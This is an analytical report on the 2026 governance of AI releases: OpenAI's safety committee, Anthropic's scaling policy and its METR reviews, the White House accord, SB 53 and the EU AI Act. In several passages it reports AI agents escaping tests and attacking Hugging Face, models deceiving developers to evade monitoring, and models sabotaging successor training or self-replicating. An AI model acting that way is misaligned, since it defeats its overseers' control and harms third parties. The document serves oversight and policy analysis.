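Staff can also write to the directors directly. In October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had publicly raised safety concerns. They published a letter to the board and the company's safety committees, calling for a halt to developing models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle (Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν*). Even if the denial is true, other employees may now hesitate to write. The committee could reassure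 them by offering a confidential channel that management does not run.

### Two boards, mostly the same people

In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the commercial board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors who joined in July run banks that are customers.

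One advantage of overlap is that directors who attend the company's board meetings know more about the business. Paragraph 8 also holds them to the mission on safety matters, whichever board they are sitting on. But they have to disregard the company's finances for one agenda item and then consider them for the next. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

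The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who served only the Foundation. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government body that evaluates AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

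Christiano brings the expertise to question a test result and a willingness to say unwelcome things. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the day he joined, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, and wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices.

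He cannot outvote the others. The Foundation's board now has eleven members, nine of whom also sit on the commercial board. The committee had four members in late 2025. If all four have stayed, it now has five, three of whom also sit on the commercial board. He arrived six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so his first chances to influence a release decision were GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. His part in either decision is not public.

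### Critics, OpenAI and the annual report

Critics accept that the committee has real authority. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal, partly because the committee can halt releases. A year later, its main complaint is that the Foundation may lack the staff, access and independence to use that power. The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher, judging that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

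OpenAI points out that it has paused training, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and required a safety review before each move from research to internal use and then to release. Taylor said that Christiano's expertise would strengthen the committee's oversight. These are good reasons to think that management has become more careful since July, but they are weaker evidence about the committee, because careful executives could have done most of this without any directors.

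Christiano wrote that people should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. OpenAI's annual report would be an obvious place to look for such evidence. Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. Not For Private Gain found none in September 2026, and there was no sign of one by early December, more than a month after the agreement's first anniversary. The paragraph sets no exact date and does not require the report to mention the committee, so a report about charitable grants alone might satisfy it.

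Not For Private Gain wants the report to cover the committee's resources, how it learns of incidents, and each time it has halted or delayed a release. It also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive a stock market listing, which the company is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. OpenAI could publish much of this without helping an attacker, such as how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long, and how long after each serious incident the committee learned of it. For the Hugging Face incident, that last figure may have been anything up to eight weeks.

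## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from fixed thresholds to reviewed risk reports

OpenAI's committee gets its power to halt releases from an agreement with a state attorney general. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decides on releases under a policy that it wrote and has revised eight times since 2023. In early versions, the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The current version relies mainly on published risk reports, some of which outsiders must review.

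### The promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping people make biological weapons. If a model passed a set capability level, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

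To meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. But Anthropic left ASL-4 and the higher levels largely undefined, much as OpenAI did with its safeguards for Critical models, so nobody could say what would count as falling behind at those levels.

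### Why Anthropic gave it up

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in.

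Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, but governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

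The new policy adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. That may be true, but any developer with a close competitor could use the same argument to justify almost any release.

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. It publicly grades its own progress toward them but does not treat them as hard commitments.

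Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two narrow cases. The first is if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor about to develop such a model can make a strong safety case and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race where developers doubt one another's safeguards, which is when the pressure to release is greatest.

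### Can Anthropic bind itself?

Critics object that a gate does not bind a company that can rewrite it. The policy's own changelog gives them material:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full rounds of tests can be six months apart instead of three | Frequent deadlines left too little time to improve the tests |
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own gets more tests, not automatically stricter safeguards | At the level first chosen, this ability did not justify ASL-3 |
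| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Misuse through jailbreaks was likelier than theft, and few employees could steal a model |
| February 2026 | The general commitment to pause disappears | Ambiguous thresholds, slow governments, safeguards beyond one company's reach |
| July 2026 | The AI research threshold no longer applies if AI speeds up research but overall progress does not accelerate | The trend might then simply continue instead of running away |

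Each reason is defensible, but the timing is awkward. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval after missing the old one by three days. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it first put ASL-3 into effect. Two weeks before version 3.0, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's higher threshold for AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

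Freezing the 2023 policy would not have worked well either, because Anthropic wrote it when language models were essentially chat programs, and a safeguard designed for those may do little for a model that works as an agent. Although Anthropic can change the policy, it has some force until then. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must propose any revision, and the board must approve it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must then publish the new text and list the differences.

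The policy lacks a notice period for revisions. Anthropic may publish a revision on the day it takes effect, so it could loosen a condition and release a model under the new wording the same day. A rule that looser conditions apply only to models whose testing has not yet begun would let Anthropic update the policy without loosening it to meet a model's launch date.

### Who writes, challenges and approves a risk report

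The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers what its models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic's experts draft the risk report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans may go ahead. The policy contains no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. Afterwards they send the board and the trust their decision, the report and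 the internal criticism.

Sending the criticism along is good practice, because TSB's directors never saw the caveats in their supplier's letter. At least 200 employees also receive the full risk report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board gets a quarterly summary of these allegations, and prompt notice if Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. But Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the risk report, are not independent of the company's success. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, and both he and Amodei are co-founders.

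The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. OpenAI's framework lets its executives use a similar argument to lower their safeguards. Anthropic's rule is stricter because it takes the decision away from executives when they are most likely to be rationalizing. Executives can still avoid the rule by arguing that the absolute risk is low, so directors should check whether the report's conclusion would still hold without its comparisons to competitors.

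Anthropic releases new models between risk reports, so a report is also not a release gate in the ordinary sense. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate risk analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant release decisions, but the policy does not require the board to see anything before a launch.

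### What triggers an outside review

The policy requires an external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each determine that a report is significantly redacted.

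Since version 3.2, which Anthropic adopted in April 2026, the trust can also request a review of any report or part of one, and it is entitled to regular briefings. Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, but the trust now has the power to approve them, so it can reject one who seems too friendly to the company. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on companies like it.

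Reviewers receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, which normally happens after the executives approve it. The review therefore comes too late to affect the current decision, though it can embarrass the company and influence the next one. Anthropic hopes reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust consider a report.

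### Models that only employees can use

Anthropic's staff can use a model for research long before the public can. A model may be more dangerous when it helps build its successor than when it chats with users, because it could sabotage the successor's training or the tests meant to detect that sabotage.

Risk reports cover an internal model if its risks in these areas could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic determines between reports that a model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next risk report must explain how the company decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

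These rules mostly cover decisions the company has already made. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the risk, not when staff start using the model. OpenAI's framework, by comparison, requires safeguards for High models before large-scale internal use. Anthropic could close the gap by requiring its Responsible Scaling Officer to sign off on every new model before staff use it for research, with the evidence and date recorded.

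### What METR found inside the company

The best-known reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. It accepts donations but no payment from developers, although they give it access to their models. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided almost no evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

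Anthropic wrote in its second report, released in August, that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on thezvi, a blog that often criticizes the industry, called the amount disclosed in the 186 pages a moderately positive surprise, assuming Anthropic had not left out the worst.

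METR was already at work on its own measurement. From August 12 to October 29, it studied the speed of Anthropic's progress, using internal test scores, data on computing power, surveys and about 15 interviews. Its findings came out on November 5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.
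- On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- About 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, though METR was very unsure of this number. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

METR also acknowledged that its estimate might be too high, because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

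The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. A board that sees results only for released products will likewise underestimate how fast its company is progressing.

In a separate review published the same day, METR compared the August report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's statement in August could still have been true. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast, which is "not yet twice". Such wording can be technically correct and leave readers with too low an estimate,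 which is a good reason to put a number and a range in an evidence pack instead.

### The redactions

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that something was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

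That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from competitors. But withholding them also means the public has to trust METR's judgment on the findings that matter most, as Infobae notes. Directors and trustees can instead ask to read the full 100 pages and to question the reviewers without management in the room.

A second arrangement gives METR better terms. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

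Other reviewers have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses which reviewers get access, a problem of independence that affects auditors across the industry. Even METR's six staff can only report what they find and cannot stop a release or an experiment.

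### The threshold Anthropic declared met

The policy's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is accelerating dramatically, probably because of automation. The second test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise see, and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

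Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. At 1.9 times the rate, it is about 65-fold (9^1.9), and the ends of METR's confidence interval give 27-fold and 470-fold. Because that range includes 81-fold, the best available measurement could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which supports the company's complaint about thresholds.

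Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on the blog thezvi. On November 10, five days after METR's report, Anthropic agreed that it had. Its amended securities filing based this conclusion on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. By counting expected progress, Anthropic avoided waiting for proof that might come too late. This also made it harder to argue that the July revision was a way to avoid the threshold.

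Under the 2023 policy, a company that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards had to pause. Under the current policy, crossing a threshold leads instead to plans for unusually ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behavior, and attempts by Anthropic to break its own safeguards. The policy also recommends that developers at this level make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor their own employees, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not guarantee that it can make that argument.

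Even the external review is not guaranteed. The policy requires one if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic's declaration was about its pace and its future models, so the company could argue that no current model counts as highly capable. The trust can settle the matter by requesting a review of the next report, due by February 2027.

### The delays, and what binds

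In his November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced several delays. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

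A six-week training delay matters to a company in a close race, but smaller-scale research continues during it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Its value depends on what Anthropic does with the time. If training starts in January regardless of the state of the company's security, Anthropic will have postponed training without adding a gate. Directors should ask which results would extend the delay.

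The 14-day wait addresses the weakest part of the policy by giving testers time with a model before it helps build the next one. But the wait is short compared with Amodei's proposal in the same essay that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

Anthropic's commitments differ in how easily it can drop them:

| Commitment | Where it comes from | What it takes to change it |
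|---|---|---|
| Regular risk reports, and outside review of some | Responsible Scaling Policy | A board vote after consulting the trust |
| Board and trust approval when marginal risk is decisive | Responsible Scaling Policy | The same |
| Delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead | Responsible Scaling Policy | The same, and Anthropic judges whether it is ahead |
| Roadmap goals | Published plan | Anthropic can revise them, though it aims not to lower a goal just because it missed it |
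| Training delay, release pause and 14-day wait | Chief executive's essay | Apparently a decision by management |

None of these is a contract that another party could sue to enforce, unlike the agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general. Anthropic describes the whole policy as voluntary and deals with its legal obligations in separate documents. A misleading statement in a securities filing can lead to liability, which gives investors some protection if Anthropic misreports a risk but doesn't require the company to reduce that risk.

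### The trust, the founders and the final say

Anthropic went public on November 19, and its new shareholders have almost no control over it. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of the share structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company they own carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders keep that vote even if they give away most of their stock, as each has pledged to do. They lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

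The trust's right to elect directors protects release decisions from shareholders who want a faster launch. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to choose most of the directors, and the trustees own no stock that would gain value from a popular release. But an amendment can change the trust's right, so its strength depends on who must consent to an amendment.

Under the policy, Amodei and McCandlish have the final say on an ordinary release. The board can overrule them, as any board can overrule its executives, but the policy does not give it a vote before launch or a set procedure for stopping one. The trust can block a decision only when marginal risk is decisive, because the policy then requires its approval. Otherwise it can request a review, which may finish after the release, or elect different directors, which would take too long to stop an imminent release.

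## The White House accord, California and the EU: outside rules for release decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the policies that govern their releases, but by late 2026 both had also signed an accord with the White House and had to comply with a California law, SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act. None of the three requires developers to get permission before a release. The AI Act comes closest, because developers must reduce the risks of their most capable models regardless of what they have promised, and the European Commission can order a model off the market.

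### The accord of September 29, 2026

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, are that each company will have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep the models from hacking other systems;
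- an internal team that checks whether the controls are working and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord set no dates, so the companies agreed on some with the administration on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

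| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), commits the companies only to "aim" for the committee meeting. The committee may also have little to review. A company could hire its auditor on December 31 and finish its standards on January 31, and its directors could then confirm that it had done both, but not that the controls work. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so directors should ask for a completion date before they approve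 the contract.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone will publish the results. The board committee has to ensure that the company fixes problems, but the company could still release a model that failed an audit before fixing it, without breaking the accord.

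The auditor's question is also too narrow for a release decision. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", which depends on what the company intended. If a developer designs a filter to stop 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and it does, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended. Management still has to decide whether the other 10% make the model too dangerous to release.

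According to National Law Review, the design has some promise because a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. The signatories acknowledge that turning the commitments into law may make sense. Until then, the accord gives a board committee a reason to demand an audit but doesn't help it decide what should happen after a bad one.

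### SB 53: developers choose the rules, then must follow them

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As passed, it covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

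The law also covers models that only employees use. A large developer's framework must explain how it handles the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state, normally every three months. It must report even if it never releases the model, but it still decides whether its staff may use the model.

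Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the law's narrow definition, a hack that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe counts as an incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face met that definition. A board that wants to hear about such events needs a broader definition than the legal one.

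Employees who work on safety risks may report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their directors every quarter.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI or Anthropic, and only the attorney general can sue for it. But the law's main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

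This approach sets no minimum level of caution for a framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules ..."

### Promising less

If breaking a published promise can bring a fine and leaving it out costs nothing, a company's lawyers will prefer fewer and vaguer promises. OpenAI now has two documents that cover much the same ground. Its Preparedness Framework of 2025 is a voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which came out in May 2026, is the document that SB 53 requires, and it also summarizes how OpenAI applies the EU's rules. They differ in several ways:

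| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
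| Release | Needs safeguards for a High or Critical model | Not allowed while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
| Development | Must halt for a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards | May continue if the remaining risk is acceptable; no separate rule for the most dangerous tier |
| Internal use | Needs safeguards before large-scale use of a High model | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |

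OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties. OpenAI adds that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the laws' computing-power thresholds.

This explanation is reasonable, and the law did make OpenAI cover more. Its legal framework addresses much smaller disasters than the voluntary policy does, as well as manipulation and loss of control. But the strictest commitment, to halt development, appears only in the voluntary policy. The legal framework also has many escape clauses. For example, OpenAI estimates risk with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and "may" ask outside experts for input. A company that only wanted to limit its liability would have written much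 the same two documents, so they are weak evidence of OpenAI's motive either way.

A dispute about SB 53 in September 2026 concerned this kind of wording. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke the law at least three times. OpenAI's framework sorts each risk into tiers from one to three, but the company published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

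The missing tiers alone may not be a violation, because OpenAI promised to publish "details" of its assessments, not the tiers. The lack of a section on loss of control is harder to defend, since SB 53 requires companies to publish a summary of the assessments they make under their frameworks. OpenAI could answer that Astra's system card reported tests of whether the model exceeded its authority, which are relevant to loss of control. If each release counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

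Regulators can reduce the incentive to promise less by setting minimum standards themselves. A board can do the same by approving one internal release standard with firm pass marks, regardless of what the company publishes, and by asking for a list of every promise in the voluntary policy that is missing from the legal one.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has since found another way to hold OpenAI to its promises. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the attack on Hugging Face and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On November 16 he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation.

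The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that such tests were under strict control and constant oversight. The caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, but the unfair competition law also covers violations of other statutes.

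Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and said it has strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

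If Bonta wins, a court could set conditions for OpenAI's tests, which SB 53 leaves to the company. The suit also shows that breaking a promise carries legal risk even after a company moves it into a voluntary document, because Bonta treats OpenAI's general assurances about safety as deceptive. This risk should discourage false assurances, but it gives lawyers another reason to keep public statements vague.

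### The EU's duty to reduce risk

Providers have less room under the EU's AI Act to avoid a duty by promising less. Since August 2025, the Act has put extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including any trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must notify the European Commission of these models, evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. For models already on the market when these duties took effect, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

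The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

The Code's safety chapter contains something very close to a go-live gate. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk, and may develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They then explain the decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office, which can see details omitted from the public version.

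Unlike the White House accord, the Code therefore connects the evidence to the decision, but the developer chooses the criteria and makes the decision. OpenAI, for example, makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a threshold. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. Directors should ask for this list, because the conditions could be used to stop a deployment if somebody checked for them after release.

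In Europe, these directors include the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU. OpenAI's framework gives that board oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. The Irish board will need to see the same test results as the board in San Francisco. Otherwise it will be relying on a sister company's confirmation, as TSB's directors did.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A Commission spokesman warned in September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU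 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far the Commission has only asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. More than 30 companies received them. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

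The two companies may argue that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers take this view. A Commission official replied that the EU would not enforce the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model got out and affected the European market. On that reading, the regulator can step in only after containment has failed. The Code's promise not to develop a model with unacceptable risks covers the period before that, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to apply it to themselves.

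### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor may see

Under the accord, companies will probably choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but they can lose their licenses and must meet published standards. The accord creates no licenses or standards for AI auditors. An evaluator that refuses developers' money, as METR does, can still depend on developers for access to models and records.

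Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, suggest ways to reduce this dependence. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. They want AI companies to set up bodies that have irrevocable funding and publish their decisions with reasons. Members would serve fixed terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. By the Oversight Board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations.

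They have an obvious interest in recommending their own approach. Meta can also restore a deleted post, whereas nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Their point about funding still applies. A company could pay an auditor several years in advance, so that it gains nothing by dismissing the auditor after a bad report. The board committee, rather than management, could appoint the auditor.

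Independent auditors also need enough access to find a problem. In its August requests, the Commission asked developers what access they give outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital. The Code calls for signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. The accord sets no terms for access, so a company could give its auditor only a polished summary and still count the result as an independent assessment.

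Much of what evaluators learn comes from talking to staff, so OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang matters for auditing. The three researchers then wrote to OpenAI's board. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the main technical contact with METR.

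According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Both thought the stated reasons were pretexts.

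In a statement, OpenAI says that all three safety researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed what information was involved, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher may break a confidentiality rule by answering an evaluator's question fully. The Safety and Security Committee could find out more by reading the investigation file and asking METR what it received.

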